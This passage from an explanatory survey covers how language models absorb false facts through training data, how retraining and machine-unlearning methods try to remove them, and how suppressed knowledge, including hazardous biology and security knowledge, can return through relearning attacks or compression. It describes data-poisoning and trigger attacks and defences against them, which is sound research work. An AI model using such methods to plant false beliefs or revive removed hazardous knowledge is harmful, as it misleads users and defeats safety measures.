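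Each card has a seven-digit code, in which a digit is 1 if the matching question names that city. Any two codes differ in four places. Suppose Paris is 0000000, Berlin is 1010101 and Rome is 0001111. The software writes the model's answers as digits too, with 1 for yes, and chooses the code with the fewest differences. If one answer is wrong, the software still chooses Paris, because the answers are closer to its code than to any other. It chooses Berlin only if the answers match Berlin's code on at least three of the four questions that separate it from Paris, or on two if a tie-break favors Berlin. Mixed answers can also lead it to choose a third city. For example, 0001101 differs from both Paris and Berlin in three places but from Rome in only one.

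Models sometimes lean towards "true" or "false" whatever the question. To cancel this, the software asks about the four named cities, S, and also about the other four, S′, and calculates

p = σ(½[ℓ(S) − ℓ(S′)]), where ℓ(S) = log P("true") − log P("false")

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the answer counts as yes if p is at least one half.

The table gives results, in per cent, for four of the eight models after training on 1,000 true or false statements per country. The direct test checks which of the two capitals the model gives a higher probability as the end of a simple sentence.

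| Model | Prefers false capital in direct test, after false training | Chooses false capital in game, after true / false training | Game accuracy, after true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 56.5 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 / 5.6 | 88.7 / 85.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 / 2.8 | 95.8 / 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 / 13.4 | 88.1 / 61.7 |

The models almost always gave the false answer in the direct test, but it rarely determined what they did in the game. They had seen the falsehood in repeated short sentences, and the results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that such training produces a narrow belief. Gemma's accuracy fell by far more than its choices of the false capital can explain, so the training had also caused other errors.

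A follow-up test shows that a model can hold a false fact without using it. One model had learned that Chile's capital was Berlin. When asked directly for Chile's currency, it correctly answered the Chilean peso, but when asked to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Only four prompts met all the conditions for this test, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

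The direct test can also miss damage. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital on this test in 15 of 33 cases. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 rounds in which its choice moved from the true capital to the false one. Two copies trained on true statements differed in this way in only about three rounds.

### Retraining on the truth

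Tian and Rizoiu first tried further training on text that left out the affected countries. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. This text was a small set of geography statements, unlike the broad mix used in ordinary pretraining. But fresh text did no better in single runs with Llama and Gemma, which still gave the false capital for 11 and 12 of 12 countries, respectively. Developers can't count on a falsehood fading once it stops appearing in the training data.

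Training on the true statements corrected the direct answers. In Llama and Gemma, the correction lasted through four times as much further training on unrelated text, and neither model gave a false capital in any of 48 factual tests. This is good evidence that the correction lasts for simple answers, though it comes from one run of each model and 12 facts.

Results on the game were much worse. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the false statements had replaced all the true ones about 11 countries. After correction, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 per cent of factual comparisons, but its average game accuracy was 10.8 per cent, below the 12.5 per cent expected from picking a card at random. Clean models that had gone through the same correction scored 88.4 per cent.

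Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions built on it. Their appendix points to a slightly different conclusion. The falsely trained models scored between 81.1 and 93.5 per cent in the game before correction, so their decisions went wrong during it. After correction, they chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 rounds, so they had not simply kept it. They had largely lost the ability to answer the game's questions, and said "true" about half the time whether or not it was correct. Even when the true and false capitals were in the same group, so that either capital gave the same answer, they were right only 39.1 per cent of the time, compared with 86.1 per cent for the corrected clean models. The earlier false training made the same correction far more destructive, but the experiment does not show why.

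In a second experiment, the team had added the false statements to text that still contained the true ones. This is closer to the Varne Bridge case, where the archive and the guidebook give different dates. Correction raised the preference for the true capital to 98.8 per cent, and game accuracy ended at 82.7 per cent, down from 88.8. Most decisions were right, but the false answer was still easier to elicit than in models that had never learned it. The true capital's lead over the false one was less than half as large. When instructed to use the false capital, the repaired models did so in 125 of 165 rounds, compared with 72 for corrected clean models.

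The evidence for the severe failure comes from three runs of one small model, each with a different set of 11 capitals. The team had planned to test three models on three kinds of fact, but in six of the nine combinations, truthfully trained models failed an initial check of whether they could play the game. In two of the remaining three, some clean models lost too much of their game ability during later training for a fair comparison. Large models may not break in the same way, but the result is still a reason to test a repaired model on tasks that use the fact and to compare it with a clean model that has had the same training.

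Training a model on true text can also lower its general performance. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 77.4 to 73.3 per cent after training on repeated true statements about a capital, and to 69.6 per cent after true statements about where the spleen is. False versions of the same statements lowered scores almost as much, so the loss came mainly from the training itself. The size of the loss depends on the test format, and in one comparison it disappeared when the test included five worked examples. Training on varied documents may do less harm than training on repeated sentences, as Sutradhar and Roger found no clear loss on MMLU in their models.

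### The number faded and the story stayed

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 people for arson. In fact, the police had taken legal action against 183 people for various offences. Some received only cautions, and 24 were charged over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately.

The team trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. They mixed 100 passages into each training set, and the false ones made up 1.76 per cent of the tokens. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others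 gave 13, 18 or 133, so searching for the original figure would have missed more than half of the false answers.

To test the effects of the number and the wording separately, the team wrote new passages that paired each count, 24 or 183, with each wording, charges or "arrests for arson". Passages that gave the correct count of 24 but described "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3 per cent of answers. Passages that gave 183 but mentioned charges led to the wrong number and no claims of arrests.

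The model also gave the false number less often as training went on, but the number's effects remained. Between an early and a late checkpoint, replies giving exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, often because the model gave 133 instead. The team checked each reply against two thresholds, 50 and 100, as a stand-in for a decision that depends on the count. The true figure is below both. Wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 checks, because 133, like 183, is above both thresholds. They also rose with neutral training, from 55 to 68, so the false posts explain only part of the error.

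The corrected posts show how hard it is to teach a model an exact figure with a small amount of true text. The models learned to say, correctly, that people had been charged, but half of their answers gave a wrong number, often 14. When the team asked for the count directly at the end of training, no model in any of the three groups answered 24. These results do not show that a model can recover from the story, because the models trained on the corrected posts had never seen the false version.

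## Unlearning: removing the influence of bad data

Unlearning is meant to remove the effects of false documents from a model, so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Training on true text is meant only to outweigh those effects. Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015, and privacy law drove most of the early work. The EU's data protection rules let people demand that a company delete their data, which the company may already have used to train a model.

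The forget set is the data to be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. A developer can delete the forget set and train a new model on the retain set, but this is very expensive for a large model. An unlearning method is meant to get the same result by changing the existing model.

Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. The formal goal therefore compares the whole range of models that each procedure might produce. If A(D) is the model that training procedure A produces from data D, S is the forget set and U is the unlearning method, exact unlearning requires

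distribution of U(A(D), S, D) = distribution of A(D \ S)

where D \ S means the training data without the forget set. This doesn't require the model to fail on questions about the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out that a model retrained without a document may still answer questions about it, because other documents taught it the same thing. If thousands of web pages date the Varne Bridge to 1926 and the developer removes one, a perfect unlearning method would change almost nothing.

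### Retraining in pieces

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 shards and trains a separate model on each. The system answers a question by combining the 20 models' answers, for instance by majority vote. Each document affects only one model, so deleting it means retraining only that model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a copy after each slice, so retraining can start from the last copy saved before the document was used.

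*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) counts SISA and full retraining as the only exact methods among the 23 it tested on image classifiers. SISA is poorly suited to language models because each model learns from only a small part of the text. It also helps little when an error is widespread. If 1,000 pages give the wrong date for the Varne Bridge and are spread randomly across the 20 shards, each shard will contain about 50 of them, so the developer has to retrain all 20 models and saves almost nothing.

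### Guarantees that don't reach large models

A weaker definition, (ε, δ)-unlearning, allows a small difference between the unlearned and the retrained model. For every set R of possible models, it requires

Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D \ S) ∈ R] + δ

Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0, and R is the set of all models that output 1926 as the year the bridge opened. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the probabilities that retraining and unlearning produce a model in R can differ by at most about 10.5 per cent of the smaller one. If retraining has a 2 per cent chance of producing such a model, unlearning has at most about a 2.2 per cent chance.

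Some methods come with a proof that they meet this standard. The proofs generally assume that the error that training reduces has a single lowest point, as it does in simple statistical models. The method can then calculate how far a deletion moves that point and add random noise to hide any remaining inaccuracy. A large neural network has many low points, and the one it reaches depends on its whole training run, so the calculation no longer gives a useful limit on the deletion's effect. Checking by experiment whether a method meets the standard would require retraining the model many times to see how the results vary. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) notes that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so most researchers settle for approximations.

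The definition comes from differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the model. A model trained this way already meets the standard for deleting one record.

However, the guarantee weakens as the number of records grows. Triantafillou and colleagues note that for the pure form of the guarantee, the standard limit for k records is kε. An ε of 0.1 for one page becomes 100 for 1,000 pages, and e^100 is a 44-digit number, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

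An attacker can also exploit a certified method's error limit. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack that plants data designed so that deleting it pushes the method past this limit, forcing the developer to retrain after all.

### Three methods used on language models

The methods in common use on language models come without proofs. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out the main ones, starting with gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. It adjusts the weights to minimise

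L_GA = average over S of log P(y | x)

where x is a prompt and y is the text to forget. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Reducing the probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent improves the score as much as reducing it from 100 per cent to 1 per cent did. The method therefore keeps changing weights long after the model has stopped producing the text, and those weights also serve other purposes. Ren and colleagues report that gradient ascent is very sensitive to its settings and can badly damage a model's general performance.

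A common remedy adds a second term that protects the retain set:

L = L_GA + λ L_retain

L_retain can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set, a method called gradient difference, or a penalty on predictions that differ from the original model's. The constant λ balances the two loss terms, which can push the same weights in opposite directions. Several later methods try to reduce this conflict.

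Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes gradient ascent slow down as it succeeds. Its loss is

L_NPO = −(2/β) × average over S of log σ(−β log r)

Here r is the text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, σ again converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Working out the gradient shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies each text's push by

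2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and this factor are both 1. With β = 1, the factor falls to 0.18 when the text's probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 when it has dropped to a hundredth. The model therefore deteriorates much more slowly.

Both methods can suppress specific wording without removing the information it conveys. Triantafillou and colleagues describe models that, after treatment with either method, stopped producing the target text but still expressed the same information in other words. The probability removed from the target text had shifted to these rewordings.

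RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the numbers inside the model. It trains the model so that one layer produces meaningless output for forget-set text and its usual output for everything else:

L_RMU = average over S of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

In this formula, h(x) is the layer's current output, h₀(x) is its original output, u is a random direction, c sets the size of the target and α sets the balance. When the input concerns the forbidden subject, later layers receive noise, so the model's answers become unreliable. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression because it controls what the model does without removing what it has learned. RMU also differs from retraining, since a retrained model would make an ordinary guess about a bridge that was absent from its training data.

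None of these three losses contains the right answer, a serious drawback when the aim is to correct a false belief. Suppose a model gives "1926" a probability of 80 per cent, the correct "1936" 15 per cent and other years 5 per cent. If unlearning removed only "1926" and scaled up the rest, the model would say "1936" 75 per cent of the time. But if "1936" started at 1 per cent and other years at 19 per cent, the model would be right only 5 per cent of the time. With RMU, a user who asks about the bridge might get no usable answer.

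### Deleting documents or deleting a claim

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for removing the effect of the listed documents, which is what the formal definition describes, and keeping "unlearning" for removing the whole pattern that those documents represent. For unlearning in this sense, the model to match is A(D \ S_full), where S_full contains every document in the training data that shows the pattern. The two goals are the same if the developer has listed all of these documents. But if the developer has listed only 20 of the 1,000 pages that make a false claim, untraining may change nothing, while unlearning should remove the claim.

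Yoon and colleagues would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting precisely listed data, and use terms such as suppression, editing and refusal for everything else, because a request to forget a fact doesn't specify which related statements the model should also stop making. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, for example, it is unclear whether it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Similarly, a web page about the Varne Bridge's ninetieth anniversary in 2016 implies the wrong opening date without stating it, so someone has to decide whether the page belongs in S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that a partial list of examples doesn't fully determine the pattern.

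Which tests make sense depends on the goal. Privacy researchers often use membership inference, which tests whether a particular document was in the training data. A model could pass that test for every listed page and still output 1926. Yoon and colleagues object to counting a model as having forgotten something when it fails to give the reference answer, because it can pass by refusing to answer. They recommend comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one or, where retraining is too expensive, with the best available substitute, such as a copy saved before the data was introduced.

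Correcting a false belief is closer to the broader goal, because it doesn't matter which pages the model has memorized as long as it stops relying on the false claim. But the model also has to learn the true answer. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that the standard for knowledge editing could be a model trained on the correct facts from the start, and that standard would suit corrections too.

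### When only some of the false documents are known

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied what a developer can do after finding bad data in the training set of a finished model. The developer may have checked a random sample and found some of the bad data, but doesn't know where the rest is or exactly how someone altered it. The share found is

γ = (bad documents found) / (all bad documents)

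Goel and colleagues judge an unlearning method by the model's accuracy on the inputs that the bad data affected and, separately, on all other inputs. Deleting bad data should improve a model's answers, whereas deleting good data for privacy reasons usually makes the model worse.

Full retraining is the standard that other unlearning methods try to match, but it fails when the developer finds only some of the bad data (γ < 1). Suppose 1,000 documents give the false date for the Varne Bridge and the developer finds 800, so γ = 0.8. Retraining without those 800 meets the definition of exact unlearning, but the new model still learns from the other 200.

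The harm done by the 200 remaining false documents depends on how many documents give the right date. If 250 do, removing the other 800 false documents lowers the false share from 80 to 44 per cent. At about that share, the models of Churina and colleagues favoured the false answer roughly 30 per cent of the time. When the false share was a tenth, they favoured it less than 10 per cent of the time. To reach a tenth, the developer would have to find all but about 28 of the 1,000 false documents. This is a rough guide, because those models trained only on statements of the test facts.

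Goel and colleagues ran tests on image classifiers, with γ from 0.1 to 1. In one test, they added a small white pattern to the corner of some training images and gave them all the same wrong label, so that the model learned to apply the label wherever the pattern appeared. In another, they swapped the labels on half the cat images and half the dog images. Even when only 1 per cent of the training data was bad, retraining without 80 per cent of the bad data was not enough to remove the harm.

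Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) sometimes did better than retraining. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data. SSD removed the effect of the white pattern when the developer had found only 10 per cent of the altered images. It failed completely on the swapped labels, and removing the pattern lowered the model's overall accuracy. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent with a variant of SSD that is less sensitive to unusual examples.

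Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, also report success with 10 per cent of the bad data found. Their method, RELOAD, relies on a gradient of the loss over the whole training set, which the developer saves at the end of training. Subtracting the gradient for the retained data leaves the gradient for the data to forget:

∇L(S) = ∇L(D) − ∇L(D \ S)

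RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in that direction, resets the weights most closely tied to the forgotten data, and trains the model again on the retained data. A company that downloads someone else's model usually won't have the saved gradient. The language model test of RELOAD also involved a different task, removing information about particular people from Llama 2.

These successes seem unlikely to carry over to false facts. The white pattern is identical in every altered image, so weights that respond to it in the known images also respond to it in the others. A page with the wrong date for a bridge looks like any other page about a bridge, so it is more like the mislabelled cats and dogs. The developer could use the known pages to search for others like them, but Goel and colleagues point out that this may be impossible when the known set is small and the errors are hard to detect.

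### Unlearning poisoned data

A list of the bad data doesn't guarantee success either. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave unlearning methods forget sets made up entirely of poisoned samples, so the methods didn't have to tell good data from bad. They still failed to remove the effects of several types of attack. The researchers concluded that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining, and warned that narrow tests can create false confidence in methods that lack provable guarantees. In the tests by Li and colleagues, success also varied greatly with the type of attack.

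Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, got much better results with plain gradient ascent. They poisoned between 2.5 and 50 per cent of the data used to fine-tune models to summarise documents. One of their attacks changed names and numbers in the example summaries. To find the poisoned examples, they estimated each example's influence on the model, then checked the most influential for signs such as factual inconsistency. Gradient ascent on the flagged examples restored 85.3 per cent of the models' original behaviour on average, using between a sixth and a quarter of the computation needed for full retraining. Recovery fell to between 78 and 82 per cent when the attacker adapted to the defence.

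These conditions favour the defender. A fine-tuning set is small, so each poisoned example has a large effect that the defender can measure and reverse. But when a model learns a false date from thousands of pretraining pages, no single page has much influence. The results are therefore encouraging for a company whose fine-tuning data contains errors, but they are little evidence that the same methods would work on errors from pretraining.

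### Football rumours in words and pictures

*OFFSIDE* (2025) tests unlearning on misinformation in models that read both text and images. It uses 640 images of 80 Premier League footballers. For each player, one image carries a false transfer rumour and another gives the corrected facts. Each image comes with 14 questions and answers, six about details such as the player's transfer fee and eight about lasting facts such as his height.

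The team first fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-VL models on the rumours along with true information, then applied five unlearning methods, and finally trained the models on the corrected facts. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 7 billion weights. The rumour score measures how closely the model's written answers match the rumour, and the choice test gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which it picks the rumour. Preference optimisation trains the model to decline to answer.

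| Method | Rumour score after unlearning | Choice test after unlearning | Rumour score after training on corrected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 9.86 | 64.4 | 8.36 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.97 | 62.7 | 8.49 |
| Gradient difference | 6.56 | 23.5 | 7.87 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions | 0.57 | 65.0 | 4.55 |
| Preference optimisation | 1.59 | 62.9 | 8.23 |
| NPO | 8.41 | 62.1 | 7.95 |

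Before it had seen any rumours, the model scored 3.67 on the rumour score and 49.4 per cent on the choice test. The method with the lowest rumour score reached 0.57, well below that baseline. The model had learned to avoid giving the answers, but it still picked them from a list as often as before. With gradient difference, by contrast, the model scored low on the choice test but included many rumours in its written answers.

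The methods also had trouble removing a rumour while keeping the lasting facts about the same player. Unlearning from text alone did not remove rumours that the model had learned from images. No method dealt with rumours shown in the picture itself, because the model read them directly off the image, and changing what a model has learned can't fix that.

Training on the corrected facts brought many of the rumours back, although none of the new text repeated them. In the 7-billion-weight model, four of the five methods ended within half a point of the score without unlearning. The fifth kept about 40 per cent of its advantage, but in the smaller model it ended at 6.14, compared with 6.73 without unlearning. All versions of the larger model learned the corrected facts well, scoring between 9.19 and 9.26 on them, but most still repeated the rumours when shown the old pictures.

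## Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

The football rumours that came back must have survived unlearning somewhere in the models' weights. This is called suppression, which means the model still holds the information but no longer gives it in its answers. Removal would take the information out of the weights, so later training on other facts could not bring it back. A tester who asks questions straight after unlearning often can't tell suppression from removal, because the model fails to answer in both cases.

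### What removal would require

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a second world in which it dates from 1949, and a model that learned that year instead. If an unlearning method removes the year completely, nobody can tell from the finished weights which world a model came from. In symbols,

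I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the weights before unlearning and U for the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as an exact year.

Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent, which is meant to remove knowledge, probably only suppresses it, as RMU does. They describe an experiment with invented biographies. Before unlearning, the model's internal representations were similar for people it was going to forget, people it would keep and people it had never read about. Afterwards, the last two groups still looked alike, but the forgotten people were far from both. The model had learned to distinguish the forgotten people, whereas real forgetting would have made them look like people it had never read about. The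 model also did worse on ordinary questions when they were placed next to a question about a forgotten person.

### A test with two groups of facts

Early relearning tests briefly trained an unlearned model on the forgotten facts and measured how quickly it recovered them. Fast recovery suggests that the facts were suppressed rather than removed, but there is no agreed threshold for "fast", and the training itself also teaches the model the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid both problems by testing the model on forgotten facts that were left out of the retraining.

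They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and chose sets of facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events. After unlearning a whole set, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. For example, a developer might unlearn the opening years of several hundred bridges, then retrain the model on all of them except the Varne Bridge's. The other years don't reveal when the Varne Bridge opened, so if the model answers "1926" again, that year must have still been in its weights, and the retraining only undid a general habit of avoiding such questions.

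A control experiment supports this reasoning. Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays, which the model had never seen, and trained it on most of them. On a multiple-choice test of the rest, the model scored at most 31.2 per cent, while guessing would score about 25 per cent.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5 per cent. Their measure was

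recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

with both accuracies measured on the facts held back. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. The paper's abstract calls this 88 per cent of "the pre-unlearning accuracy", which leaves out the fact that the original model had been through the retraining too.

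The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returns, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 70 per cent, a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of about 36 per cent. At a rate of 88 per cent, the unlearned model scores 61.6 per cent and has recovered about 81 per cent of the original's lead over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still there. Retraining brought most of the dates back even when RMU had been applied strongly enough to reduce accuracy on other knowledge to 25 per cent.

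Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half, so the information had to still be in the first half. Suppression lowered accuracy on those birthdays to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of them quickly raised it to 83 per cent.

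The test can show that knowledge was suppressed more reliably than it can show that knowledge was removed. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that undoing some of the changes would leave the other facts hidden. The results also depend on how the model learned the facts. When Deeb and Roger taught the model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 per cent for the other two methods, not far above chance. This result comes from a single dataset, but it suggests that experiments on freshly taught facts, including the football rumours, may make unlearning look more durable than it is for errors from pretraining.

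### Recovery that nobody intended

A developer can accidentally undo unlearning by fine-tuning a model. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) cite a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel but reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. Researchers had mostly attributed such cases to the fine-tuning data sharing a topic with the unlearned text, but Yoon and colleagues found that similarity in sentence form matters more.

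They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights that had learned all the answers and made it unlearn ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of text and asked it for the ten authors' full names. The first set asked for other facts about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of different authors.

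To measure how alike two sentences are in form, the team used

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. They also revived more names with all three unlearning methods the team tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, text about the same authors revived nothing, even after long fine-tuning, while the similar sentences about strangers brought names back within a few steps.

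This fits with suppression. The model had learned to fail at a certain kind of question, and training it to answer that kind of question reversed this. Similarly, training on a list of opening years for other bridges might bring back "1926" more readily than training on an essay about the Varne Bridge's engineering. Removing every mention of the Varne Bridge from the new training data would not prevent this.

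The team's reanalysis of an earlier benchmark, BLUR, is harder to interpret. BLUR had linked recovery to topic, but its on-topic texts were also larger, which gave the model more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues made the number of steps equal, the on-topic texts largely lost their advantage. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler revived about as much knowledge as text about the books. They explain this by noting that the filler was about as similar to the test questions as the other texts were. But it could also mean that almost any further training weakens suppression.

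Their remedy is to rewrite the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning, so that the model can't link forgetting to one form. They report that this suppresses accidental recovery and does less damage to the model's other abilities.

Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, may also bring unlearned knowledge back. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, list it among the ordinary steps that can do this, but they cite earlier work and did not measure the effect themselves. Rounding could undo unlearning that changes the weights only slightly. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values become 0.4 when rounded to one decimal place. Developers therefore need to test the compressed version that users will run.

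### Training against small changes in the weights

Sharpness-aware training tries to make unlearning withstand later changes to the weights. Ordinary unlearning looks for weights with a low loss L, meaning that the model rarely gives the unwanted output. The sharpness-aware version looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the most harmful small change:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + ε), for all ε no larger than ρ

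Here ε is a change to the weights θ, and ρ limits its size. For small changes, the worst loss is approximately L(θ) + ρ‖∇L(θ)‖, where the second term measures how steeply the loss rises nearby. Suppose two versions of a model both have a loss of 0.1, but their slopes are 5 and 0.2. If ρ is 0.05, their worst-case losses are about 0.35 and 0.11. The second version is therefore better by the measure that sharpness-aware training minimizes, although the two are equal under ordinary training.

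Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, applied this to false statements by models that describe pictures, which sometimes mention objects that aren't there. LLaVA-v1.5-7B made this mistake in 49.4 per cent of its captions. Standard unlearning reduced the figure to 41.8 per cent, but retraining on only 140 examples of the old errors brought it back to 48.9. The sharpness-aware version reduced it to 34.4 per cent, and the same retraining raised it only to 34.6. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it more, to 37.9 per cent.

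The method held up less well on a second model, mPLUG-Owl-7B. Errors fell from 69.6 to 37.3 per cent and then rose to 45.8 per cent after retraining, so the model lost about a quarter of the improvement. With standard unlearning, it lost about 60 per cent. Fang and colleagues tested their own method, and they measured mistakes about pictures, which may behave differently from remembered facts.

An outside test of sharpness-aware training on remembered facts gave mixed results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Deeb and Roger's design with Llama 3.1 8B. When sharpness-aware training was added to gradient ascent, unlearning reduced knowledge of historical dates from 68.4 per cent to 25.8 per cent, but retraining brought it back to 63.7 per cent. Sharpness-aware training did much better when combined with other defences.

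### Changing what later training leaves alone

Xiao and colleagues also suggest why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They collected the lists of numbers that the model produces internally for the text to be forgotten, and measured how much these lists vary in different directions. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation, and many minor ones account for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions. Later training on similar text often reversed more than 90 per cent of those changes, but a much smaller share of the changes in minor directions.

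Their theory gives the share of a change that t steps of retraining undo as approximately

1 − exp(−c σ² t)

where σ² is the amount of variation in that direction and c is a constant. Suppose ct equals 3. In a direction with σ² = 1, retraining undoes about 95 per cent of the change. In a direction with σ² = 0.01, it undoes about 3 per cent. The derivation assumes that the model responds to small weight changes in a nearly linear way, so the formula is only a rough guide for a real model.

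The resulting method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor ones. It worked best with two other techniques. The first, MLP breaking, alters the outputs of the feed-forward layers until they no longer resemble the originals. The second, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), removes from each weight update the patterns that the text being unlearned shares with most other text.

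The table shows how well the model knew the historical dates, measured as the average probability (in per cent) it gave to the right option. Guessing would score about 25. The last column gives its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other dates | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | – | 65.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 46.1 | 64.0 | 63.9 |
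| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| MLP breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 60.8 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 64.6 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + sharpness-aware training | 26.6 | 36.9 | 64.3 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |

With the last combination, the model recovered only about 14 per cent of its original lead over guessing, compared with about 90 per cent for gradient ascent, and it lost little general knowledge. Much of the improvement came from CIR, because adding MCU to MLP breaking alone reduced the final score only from 51.5 to 49.5.

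MCU also passed a harder test, in which the team retrained the unlearned model to imitate the original model's internal numbers on some of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge in computer security rose only from 25.8 to 28.7 per cent with MCU, but returned to 58.6 per cent, about the original level, with gradient ascent. Results on Gemma 2 and Qwen3 were mostly better with MCU than without it.

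However, sharpness-aware training did better than MCU after ordinary retraining with the computer security questions, when each was added to MLP breaking and CIR (28.5 against 31.6 per cent). This result appears only in the study's appendix, and the main text calls the benefits of sharpness-aware training limited. The held-back groups were small, with roughly 41 security questions and 29 biology questions, so differences of a few points may not mean much. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether MCU withstands compression or persistent questioning.

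### Preventing new suppressors

Li and colleagues trace the same weakness to individual weights. They argue that unlearning leaves in place the weights that produce an answer and turns previously idle weights into suppressors that cancel it out. Later training disturbs the suppressors, and the answer returns.

Their method, dual-constrained erasure, estimates each weight's contribution to the unwanted answer:

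contribution = weight × gradient of log P(unwanted answer)

A positive contribution means that the weight supports the answer. The method then multiplies each proposed change by

1/(1 + αf) × 1/(1 + βh)

where f measures how important the weight is to other knowledge, and h is 1 if the weight does not support the unwanted answer and 0 if it does. The constants α and β set how strict the two limits are. Li and colleagues describe the second limit as a strict ban, but with their setting of β = 20 it still lets through about a twentieth of each change.

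On Llama 3 8B, the method lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 31.9 per cent, and retraining raised it only to 32.5. Gradient ascent lowered it to 37.6 per cent, and retraining raised it to 52.4. The method's results on computer security questions were similar, with retraining raising accuracy from 27.3 to 27.4 per cent. In a separate experiment on refusing harmful requests, a smaller model refused 88.6 per cent of them after retraining, but only 81.2 per cent when the team left out the second limit. This result supports the team's explanation, although the experiment tested behaviour, not facts.

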